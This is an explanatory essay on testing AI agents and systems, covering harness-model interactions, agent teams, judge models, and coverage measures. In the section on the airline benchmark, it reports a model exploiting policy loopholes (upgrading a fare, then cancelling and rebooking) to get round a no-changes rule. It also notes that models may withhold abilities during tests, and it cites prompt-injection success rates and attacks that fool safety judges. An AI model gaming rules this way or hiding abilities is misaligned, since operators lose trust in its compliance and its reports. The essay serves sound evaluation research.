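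Even the high figures for whole agents apply only to how the agents rank on similar tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings. A retailer could trust that one agent beats another on a customer-service benchmark without trusting that it will handle 80% of the retailer's own cases.

### Failures that belong to a pairing

Leaderboards leave out many combinations of model and harness, so analysts have to estimate the missing results statistically. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ran every pairing of four harnesses and four models on four benchmarks. They also ran the four harnesses with three of the models on two more benchmarks that require image input. Every pair attempted the same tasks four times with the same tool permissions and resource limits. Including some extra conditions and reference systems,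 the study produced 52,168 trajectories.

These are the mean scores, out of 100, on ClawMark, which tests office-like workflows that last several simulated days:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.7 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 61.2 |

Kimi's failure in Codex CLI comes from the combination of the two. Kimi has the highest score in the table with OpenCode, and the other two models do well enough in Codex CLI. An evaluator who tested Kimi in no other harness would have blamed the model, or blamed Codex CLI if they had tested it with no other model.

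The runs did not crash, either. Zhang and colleagues measure a valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally and produce something the benchmark can grade, whether right or wrong. Kimi's rate was 100% in Codex CLI and over 99% in Pi CLI. The researchers also found attempts in which the model stated an action in its reasoning but never issued it. These made up 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI, and none in the other two harnesses. But within each harness, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

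To measure such pairings more generally, Zhang and colleagues compute an interaction residual for valid completion:

Δ = (rate for the pair) − (model's average) − (harness's average) + (overall average).

A residual of zero means that the model's and the harness's averages together predict the pair's rate. For Kimi in Codex CLI, the residual was −17.6 percentage points on a set of 45 software repair tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts. Over all six benchmarks it was +0.1, so an evaluator who saw only the aggregate would find nothing unusual about this pair.

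Changing the harness also changed which model scored higher. On the software repair tasks, MiniMax led DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview 62.8 to 32.2 in OpenCode but trailed it 30.6 to 36.1 in Codex CLI. With so few tasks, DeepSeek's small lead in Codex CLI could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of MiniMax's 30-point lead.

Some results did hold across harnesses. DeepSeek's valid completion rate, averaged over four benchmarks, stayed between 91.3% and 94.0% in every harness. Zhang and colleagues also score each harness by its "fit" with a model. Fit is the harness's score from valid completions as a percentage of the best score any of the four harnesses achieved with that model. OpenCode had the best average fit across models, about 87 out of 100, and still ranked first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark. A developer who doesn't yet know which model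 customers will use therefore has some reason to choose OpenCode. But Codex CLI fitted Qwen better, at 91, and fitted Kimi at only 60.

Improvements to a harness may not transfer between models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that automatically adapts a software security harness to a particular model. The harness it built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 percentage points but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. A harness built for Gemma itself raised Gemma's success rate by 32.2 points. If the retailer replaces its model, its earlier work on the harness could therefore make the new model perform worse.

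### Whether a harness makes a model safer

All this evidence concerns ability. For safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without a harness on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In over 60,000 evaluations, two harnesses each changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. A third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model, and combines their replies. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

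Much of that fall may come from a change in question format. The benchmark questions were multiple choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the copies answered as if the question were open-ended. Gringras found that this change alone could move a measured safety score by about 5 to 20 points. The average also combines rises and falls. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

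The small average effects come from question-answering benchmarks, so they don't show that testing the bare model is enough for an agent, which also faces indirect prompt injection and can do damage with its tools. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 test cases in which an agent meets such a hidden instruction during an ordinary job. It tests four models in each of three harnesses and two more models in one harness, with three runs per case. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which a language model judged from the records that the attacker's aim was achieved.

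| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

DeepSeek and GLM look equally safe in OpenClaw. Moving both to Hermes cuts GLM's rate by more than half and raises DeepSeek's. A retailer that chose between them using the OpenClaw figures would not have known that the choice mattered. The model still makes a difference, since Kimi has the highest rate in all three harnesses, though only slightly in Hermes.

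GLM explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of its runs in OpenClaw, but attacks succeeded in 54.7% of the runs. At least 46.9% of all runs therefore included both an identified risk and a successful attack. A test that measured only whether the model recognises malicious instructions would have given it a high score.

A harness can also add protection that the model lacks. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) presents a method for finding a security harness suited to a given model and kind of work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, the resulting harness blocked every attack while the agent still completed 82.8% of its legitimate tasks. The attacks were a fixed set, so this is only weak evidence that the harness would stop an attacker who adapts to it. On another benchmark, an adaptive attacker with 16 tries per task succeeded in up to 18% of cases. The paper also found that a fixed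 security harness could make one model much less useful and leave another exposed.

The people who use a model are part of the setting too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a medical diagnosis trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above doctors with conventional resources, while doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points above them. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently before the model combined their assessments. Doctors then reached 82 to 85% accuracy, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

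### Teams of agents

A developer can also change a system by running several copies of one model as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent. In the main experiment, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, every patient with sepsis whom the program misses dies. The researchers asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average.

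No program could do both, because catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, that brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many sepsis patients to leave untreated to save money, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

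In the single-agent condition, one agent did all the work. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent, with no direct messages between the agents. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers repeated each condition about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

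More capable models did not always make worse teams. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The retailer therefore could not estimate a team's score by subtracting a standard allowance for teamwork from a single agent's score.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. In sepsis teams, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs. The coding agents kept to their own modules, which is often what a developer wants, but as a result none of them tested the whole system.

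Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours could account for 84% of it. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structure at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so the correlation does not prove that these behaviours caused the difference, even on the sepsis task.

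The experiments on remedies are stronger evidence. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably help either. In the best remedy, the manager first wrote a safety specification, and one coding agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. This raised the sepsis score 31.8 points above the ordinary team's, and above the single agent's. On the recommender, it closed most of the gap with the single agent for most models, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short.

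The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and business goals. The agent teams also produced cheaper programs, so the study partly measures a different choice between two stated aims. Still, both conditions used the same weights, and testing one agent would not have revealed how the team would choose.

### Testing the deployed system

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from the Singapore AISI, a government-backed AI safety body, starts from the same distinction. It notes that a model that tends to make things up might give a false historical date in general use, but invent a refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. An agent with tools could also process the wrong refund, or claim to have taken an action it never took.

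The institute advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the real guardrails, filters and memory in place. Tools should return realistic outputs, in an environment isolated enough that no test affects live services. The test cases should resemble the system's real work, so a tool that writes up medical consultations needs conversations between doctors and patients, not multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should check both the outcome and how the agent reached it, including whether it accurately reports what it did. If the system does badly, they should test its components to find the fault. When customer data leaks, for example, component tests show whether to repair the payment tool or the output filter.

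This is sensible advice for the retailer, but following it is expensive and gives up the comparability that model benchmarks provide. A retailer that tests its own refund agent thoroughly learns little about other companies' agents. The institute acknowledges that system tests depend so much on their context that results from different deployments are hard to compare.

### The case for testing models

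A company about to release a model has no deployed system to test, and it cannot know every harness its customers will build. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, call work on the general-purpose model "upstream" safety and work on a system in its context of use "downstream" safety.

The argument for testing upstream is that a model's capabilities limit what anyone can do with it. If a model cannot plan a cyberattack even with the best tools and instructions, then none of the thousands of systems built on it can use it to plan one, so one evaluation covers them all. The test has to include a good harness, because a bare model may fail at something it could do with tools. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes this approach. It applies to providers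 of general-purpose models, not to AI systems, but it asks those providers to consider the software into which others will foreseeably integrate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities as fully as likely misusers could, for instance with tools or further training.

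Safety depends on the most a model can do in any harness, but evaluators see only the most it did in the harnesses they tried. The difference can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some agent tasks, the method used to draw out a model's abilities made more difference than moving from one model version to the next. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds that behavioural tests give no upper limit unless the model cooperates, because a model that withholds an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Model evaluations can therefore show that a danger exists, but to rule one out, the developer needs a wide safety margin and some reason to think that the model was not withholding abilities.

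*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, is the best-known objection to this approach. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message that asks someone to open a link, with only the linked page being malicious. The model that writes the email never sees that page, so it could reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners.

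The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. It also calls for red teams to find out what attackers could achieve with the newest models, so that defenders have early warning. That is close to a capability evaluation, so there is less disagreement than the essay's title suggests. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

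The upstream argument is much weaker for tendencies than for capabilities. If a model completes a cyberattack in one harness, anyone who copies the harness can probably repeat the attack, so evaluators can concentrate on the most powerful harnesses they can build. No single harness is enough for testing tendencies, because a powerful harness need not bring out a model's worst behaviour, and a good result in it does not carry over to weaker ones. Mythos Preview caught most of the sepsis cases when it worked alone but missed most of them as a team of nine agents. A supplier who had tested only the single agent would have had no reason to expect this.

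## How a test decides that behaviour is acceptable

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether observed behaviour is correct. It hardly arises for the refund agent's date function, which can only return yes or no. But when a customer asks for her money back 45 days after delivery, the agent could refuse in one sentence or five, with or without an apology, and with or without an offer to pass the case to an employee. A test that requires the agent to match one good reply will fail all the other good ones.

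Loosening the comparison causes the opposite error. A test that passes any reply containing "unfortunately" also passes "Unfortunately you are late, but your $180 is on its way". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that what counts as acceptable may also depend on who is asking. A customer needs a plain reason, while an employee who takes over the case needs the rule and the dates. Testers therefore combine several oracles, each of which checks only part of the behaviour.

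### Rules and final states

Schema and rule checks need the fewest resources. A schema lists the fields a message must have, such as an order number, an amount and a currency for a payment request. A rule restricts the values or the steps, for example by capping the amount at $200 or requiring the agent to look up the delivery date before it pays. These checks catch malformed calls and breaches of any rule a program can test against the record. They miss a well-formed $180 payment to a customer who lied about a fault.

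A test's grader can reject good work. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grader expected 96.124991…, so it marked 96.12 wrong. After Anthropic corrected this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

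The guide advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. This is good advice for most functions, but some safety requirements apply to the steps themselves. If the agent must verify a customer's identity before making a payment, a correct payment without that check is still a failure.

A final-state check reads the databases after the run. Order 1001 should have one refund, the payment provider should show $180 going to the right card, and no other order should have changed. This catches an agent that claims to have made a refund but didn't. The check misses harm that leaves no trace in those tables, such as telling one customer another customer's address. The tester also has to anticipate every acceptable outcome. If a customer asks for store credit and gets it, a check that looks for a card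 payment will fail the run.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, measured how often such checks go wrong. Experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents, from five benchmarks, as successes or failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, and the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that the built-in checker of AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone agents, was more accurate. It passed 87.2% of the successful runs, and 98.6% of its passes were correct. But somebody has to write such a checker for each task.

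### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how outputs should relate when the tester changes the input in a known way. Let f(x) be the agent's decision on refund request x, and let T be a change to the request. If T only rewords the request, the relation is f(T(x)) = f(x). The tester can check whether this holds without knowing whether the customer deserves a refund.

Some relations allow the decision to change in only one direction. If T moves the delivery date ten days further into the past, an approval may become a refusal, but a refusal should never become an approval. If T changes only the customer's name, the decision should stay the same. Fairness researchers run this last test to look for bias, so the two fields already share this oracle.

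These relations catch inconsistent decisions but miss errors that the agent makes consistently. An agent that refuses everybody satisfies all three, and so does one that applies a 40-day limit instead of 30. The tester must also be sure that the change is irrelevant to the decision. Rewording "I think it arrived broken" as "it arrived broken" makes the customer's claim stronger, so a different decision might be right.

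Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, the tester has to compare rates instead of single answers. Suppose the agent refuses the original request in 45 of 50 runs and the reworded one in 40 of 50. The difference of ten percentage points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Ma and colleagues suggest a related test for code generation, in which a model receives 100 equivalent descriptions of one function and should produce working code for at least 95% of them. This test also needs an ordinary oracle to tell whether the code works.

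### Semantic similarity

Another substitute scores how closely the agent's reply resembles a reference reply. ROUGE counts shared words or phrases. BERTScore and related methods turn text into vectors, u and v, and compare their directions, usually by the cosine u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).

Scoring a reply by its word overlap with a reference answer can rank a wrong reply far above a right one. If the reference is "Your refund of $180 is approved", the wrong reply "Your refund of $180 is not approved" contains all six of its words, while the right reply "We have sent the money back to your card" contains one. Vector methods handle paraphrase better, but El Filali and Bedar point out that they still measure closeness to a reference and do not verify that the reply is true. The tester also has to choose a passing threshold, which Ma and colleagues consider a key difficulty. Similarity can catch a reply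 about the wrong subject and can help find replies that changed between two versions of an agent, but it is unreliable for catching a wrong amount or a missing "not".

### People and language models as judges

A human grader can work from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives the true reason for the refusal" and "promises nothing that the policy forbids". People can notice a misleading or insulting reply that no rule covers. But they are slow and expensive, and they may disagree.

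How much annotators disagree depends on what they are grading. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people scored agents' runs from 0 to 3. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of the tool calls but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness, where almost a third of the scores differed by two points or more. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators applied a safety criterion written for each case and agreed on 97.2% of 216 runs. Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the experts disagree, the retailer should probably fix the rubric before concluding that the agent is at fault.

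A language model can apply the same rubric to thousands of conversations overnight. For the refund agent, a judge model could read the policy, the order record and the conversation, then decide whether the agent gave the true reason for its refusal. It can handle paraphrase and context, but it may overlook a detail in a long record, and it has no access to information missing from the record. Wording can also mislead it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of a model's outputs could increase a safety judge's miss rate for harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points, and that deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful output as safe.

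Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check for violations visible in tool arguments, results or state changes, and a model to judge only those that need interpretation. The judge is not told which experimental condition a run came from. The study excludes runs that have an unresolved judgement and no other violation. This could bias the measured violation rate if unclear runs contain more violations than clear ones.

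### Who sets the standard

All these methods need someone to supply a standard. A software tester usually gets it from a specification. The retailer chose 30 days, and the tester doesn't judge whether that is fair. A safety evaluator often has to define the harm before testing for it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges used in jailbreak research, shows how much a test's result depends on its definition of harmful behaviour. Human labellers scored replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, which included partial answers with heavy caveats. They also told labellers to judge the model's intent and compliance, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. This definition suits a test of whether safety training holds. An evaluator estimating risk from what an attacker could achieve might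 call the same code harmless, so the two definitions can give different failure rates for identical outputs.

Law and official guidance also leave open what counts as acceptable behaviour. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and generally protected speech in the United States, so evaluators in the two countries could reasonably judge the same chatbot reply differently. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little guidance on what the evaluation should contain. NIST's risk management framework calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't define what makes an evaluation sufficient.

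Once an evaluator has written a precise criterion, as *LPS-Bench* does for each case, the criterion works much like a specification. The fields therefore differ mainly in who writes the standard and how widely people agree on it, although business rules can also be disputed.

### The flight that the agent was supposed not to change

τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service from the company Sierra, includes tasks in which an agent works for an airline. It must follow a written policy while another model plays the customer. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the grader expects a refusal.

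Claude Opus 4.5 found a way round this. The policy let all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin, and it let passengers in higher cabins change flights. Its solution was to upgrade the customer, who would pay the difference, and then change the flights. The grader marked this as a failure.

Three Anthropic documents describe the case with different emphasis. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but acknowledges that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or objective in an unintended way. The engineering guide says that the model found a better solution for the user. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, is more critical and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled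 a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". When the testers rewrote the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

The right verdict depends on what the test was supposed to measure. If it was meant to measure compliance with the written policy, the grader was wrong about the upgrade, because the policy explicitly permitted both steps and the customer would pay for a class of ticket that allows changes. If it was meant to measure whether the agent respects its employer's apparent intention, the failing verdict is easier to defend, particularly in a variant the system card describes, where the customer moves back to a cheaper cabin after the change. The benefit to the user doesn't settle the matter, because the agent was also working for the airline.

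The refund agent shows why the second test matters. When it split a $900 refund into five payments, it also complied with the wording of its $200 limit, but the limit exists so that an employee sees large refunds, and few retailers would accept the result. A tester could record separate verdicts on whether the agent followed the written rule and whether it served the rule's purpose, and treat a difference between them as a reason to rewrite the policy.

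The grading also affected comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also covered other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes don't account for the whole change. Anthropic had an interest in the result, though it submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers. It advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

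### How often model judges agree with people

Researchers check a model judge by having people label a sample of the runs it judged. The table compares Wang and colleagues' study of phone agents with *LPS-Bench* and three other safety benchmarks from 2026: *EUDAIMONIA*, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* and *DailySafe*.

| Study | What people labelled | People agree with each other | Judge agrees with people |
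|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone-agent runs, success or failure | 88.4% | 76.4% to 90.9%, depending on the judge |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 model replies, violation or not | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 agent runs, safe or unsafe | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 agent runs, each with its own safety criterion | 97.2% | 96.2%, on the 210 runs where both people agreed |
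| *DailySafe* | 300 agent runs, safe or unsafe | — | 89.7% |

In most of these studies, a good judge agrees with a person about as often as another person does. The check in *DailySafe* may somewhat overstate its judge's agreement with people, because it included a case-by-case review of disagreements, which could have moved the human labels towards the judge's. All the figures apply only to runs like those in the sample.

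In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges, and none exceeded 70% precision. Experts therefore rated as failures at least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful. Those judges used older models such as GPT-4o and were tested on different tasks, so comparing their results with the higher 2026 figures does not directly measure progress.

Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs that it rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 errors were failed runs that it accepted, often because it overlooked a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. If the retailer replaced one of these judges with the other, its agent would appear to get better or worse even though it had not changed.

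More elaborate judging does not always help. In the same study, a simple judge that looked at up to 48 screenshots was never significantly less accurate than the five more specialised methods. *iOSWorld* (2026) found that larger judges did not agree better with people on its phone-agent tasks. Access to evidence may matter more. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with experts on 50 runs of research agents. Agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.53 for a judge that read only the transcript and 0.75 for one that could also inspect the code, logs and data. The second judge also had a more detailed procedure, so access alone may not explain the difference.

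Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If 2% of runs contain a violation, a judge that flags nothing agrees with people on 98% of them, but its kappa is 0. Kappa has its own weakness when violations are rare, because a few disagreements can pull it close to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the same judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly below zero for two others. The researchers attribute the low values largely to this effect, together with disagreements over very long logs.

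### Correcting for the judge's errors

Neither agreement nor kappa tells the retailer how many violations occurred. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 runs and flags 6% of them for forbidden refunds. Human labels on other runs show that it catches 90% of true violations and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs. If θ is the true share of violations, the flagged share is

0.06 = 0.90θ + 0.04(1 − θ),

which gives

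θ = (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%.

Of the 10,000 runs, about 233 contain a violation, and the judge flags 209 of them. It also flags 391 of the 9,767 clean runs, so almost two-thirds of its 600 flags are false. Yet the judge agrees with people on about 96% of runs, which matches or exceeds almost every other figure in the table.

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on errors in screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates used here. The formula assumes that the human labels are correct, that the judge is more likely to flag a violation than a clean run, and that its two error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones. The share of violations may differ between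 the two sets, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a run contains a violation. The 10,000 runs must also represent whatever use the retailer wants to draw conclusions about.

The estimate is sensitive to the rate of false flags. It falls to 1.2% if that rate is 5% instead of 4%, and rises to 3.4% if the rate is 3%. If the retailer measured the error rates on 50 violations and 200 clean runs, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.1%. Labelling 2,000 clean runs instead of 200 narrows it to between 1.2% and 3.5%. When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false flags, so labelling more clean runs helps more than finding more violations.

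A judge's error rate in one setting may not hold in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy fell close to chance across different attacks and models, and that part of some attacks' measured success came from judges' mistakes. However, its sample was deliberately hard, since people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model. The denominator of the formula, here 0.86, is called Youden's J. Any mismatch in the error rates is multiplied by 1/J, so it grows only slightly here but about tenfold when J is 0.1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one such comparison, the corrected scores put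 the less accurate model ahead with apparent confidence. The retailer therefore needs fresh human labels when it changes the agent's model, unless it has evidence that the judge makes the same errors on both models.

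## Coverage: how much of a system the tests exercise

The refund agent could pass a thousand tests that all send it nearly the same request, and its testers would learn little about how it handles other requests. Coverage is the share of a set of elements, such as lines of code, neurons or kinds of customer request, that a test suite exercises. Testers use it to find what they have left untested. How useful it is depends on how closely the elements correspond to the ways the system can fail.

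### Lines, branches and mutants

Suppose the retailer's payment tool uses this function to decide whether a refund may go ahead:

```
def may_refund(days, amount, approved):
    answer = "no"
    if days <= 30:
        if amount <= 200 or approved:
            answer = "yes"
    return answer
```

The value `approved` is true if an employee has agreed to the refund. Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. One test of a $180 refund after 10 days runs all five lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach. The test reaches only one of the two outcomes of each `if`, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding tests of a $180 refund after 45 days and a $900 refund after 10 days without approval brings it to 100%.

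Neither figure depends on whether the tests check the answer, so a test that calls the function and ignores the result counts in full. Mutation testing addresses this by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

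Of five mutants of the refund function, the first test kills two, one that changes `or` to `and` and one that changes the final "yes" to "no". The other three survive because no test comes close enough to either limit. One changes `days <= 30` to `days < 30`, one changes the number 30 to 31, and one changes `amount <= 200` to `amount < 200`. The suite therefore has a mutation score of only 40% despite full branch coverage. Tests at 30 days, at 31 days and at $200.00 kill the survivors. A sixth mutant, which deletes `or approved`, would still survive because none of the six tests involves an approved refund.

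These measures are informative because of how people write programs. A suite provides no evidence that a line works if no test runs it. Programmers usually add a branch because some cases need different treatment, so an untested branch often means an untested case. Low coverage is therefore a clear warning, but high coverage is weaker evidence, partly because tests cannot cover code that is missing. The function has no line that adds up earlier payments, so the agent could still pay out $900 in five parts even if the suite had perfect coverage scores.

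### From lines to neurons

Code coverage works poorly on the model itself. The numbers inside a language model's network change from prompt to prompt, but the code that runs it performs much the same multiplications whatever the text, so one harmless prompt exercises most of that code.

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting the neurons that tests activate, using a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer of the network into one new number, its activation. In the analogy, a neuron corresponds to a line of code, and a high activation to running that line. A neuron that no test activates may contribute to behaviour that nobody has checked.

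Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula for such measures:

coverage = (1/|U|) · Σ φ(f(u, D)), summed over every unit u in U.

f is the network, D is the test suite, U is the set of units to cover, and f(u, D) is the list of values that unit u takes across the tests. In the classic form, each unit is one neuron, and φ is 1 if the largest value in the list is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is then the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

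A network small enough to work by hand has two neurons. It decides on refunds from the days since delivery, d, and the amount in dollars, a:

h₁ = max(0, d − 45)

h₂ = max(0, a − 200)

The network refuses if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0 and pays otherwise. The policy allows 30 days, but the network learned a limit of 45 from old cases. Let t be 10. A request for $100 after 60 days gives h₁ = 15 and h₂ = 0, so the network correctly refuses and coverage is 50%. A request for $400 after 10 days gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 200, so the network correctly refuses again and coverage reaches 100%. A request for $100 after 40 days leaves both neurons at 0, so the network pays, which breaks the policy. This last input adds no coverage, so a tester who chose inputs only to raise coverage would have no reason to try it.

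Branch coverage can miss a wrong limit in the same way, as the surviving mutants showed. But neuron coverage has the further problem that its result depends on the threshold t. If t is 20 instead of 10, the same two tests cover only one neuron, because h₁ never exceeds 15. Line coverage needs no threshold, since a line either ran or did not.

If we double the first neuron, so that h₁ = max(0, 2d − 90), and halve its weight, the network refuses if h₁/2 + h₂ is greater than 0. It still makes the same decision on every possible request, but its coverage at a threshold of 20 is now 100%, because h₁ reaches 30. Two networks that behave identically can therefore get different scores from the same tests. Some later criteria avoid this by comparing each neuron's output with its range on the training data.

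Neurons also differ from branches in code because nobody designed the neurons to distinguish cases. A tester can usually find the reason for a branch in the specification, but training adjusts all the weights together, and one neuron may contribute to many unrelated answers. Unlike a line of code that doesn't run, a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output.

Researchers proposed many refinements to coverage criteria after 2017, mostly for image classifiers. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues warned that such criteria could be misleading for neural networks, and Yizhen Dong and colleagues reported limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

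### Does neuron coverage respond to errors?

Ren and colleagues studied the same question in transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. They applied seven criteria to models of three designs: encoder-only models such as BERT, which turn a text into a representation suited to classifying it; decoder-only models such as Llama 2, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time, as current chat models do; and T5, which combines the two designs. The largest model has 7 billion parameters and all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026. Some criteria have several settings, so there are 11 settings in all and 33 configurations across BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

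The main experiment tests whether coverage rises when a suite contains inputs that cause errors. It takes 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and alters each in two ways. One adds noise, such as "Htow" for "How", which leaves the model's answer unchanged. The other is an attack, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", which makes the answer wrong. The experiment then adds either the noisy texts or the attack texts to the original suite. If coverage is a good guide to errors, the attack texts should raise it much more than the noisy ones.

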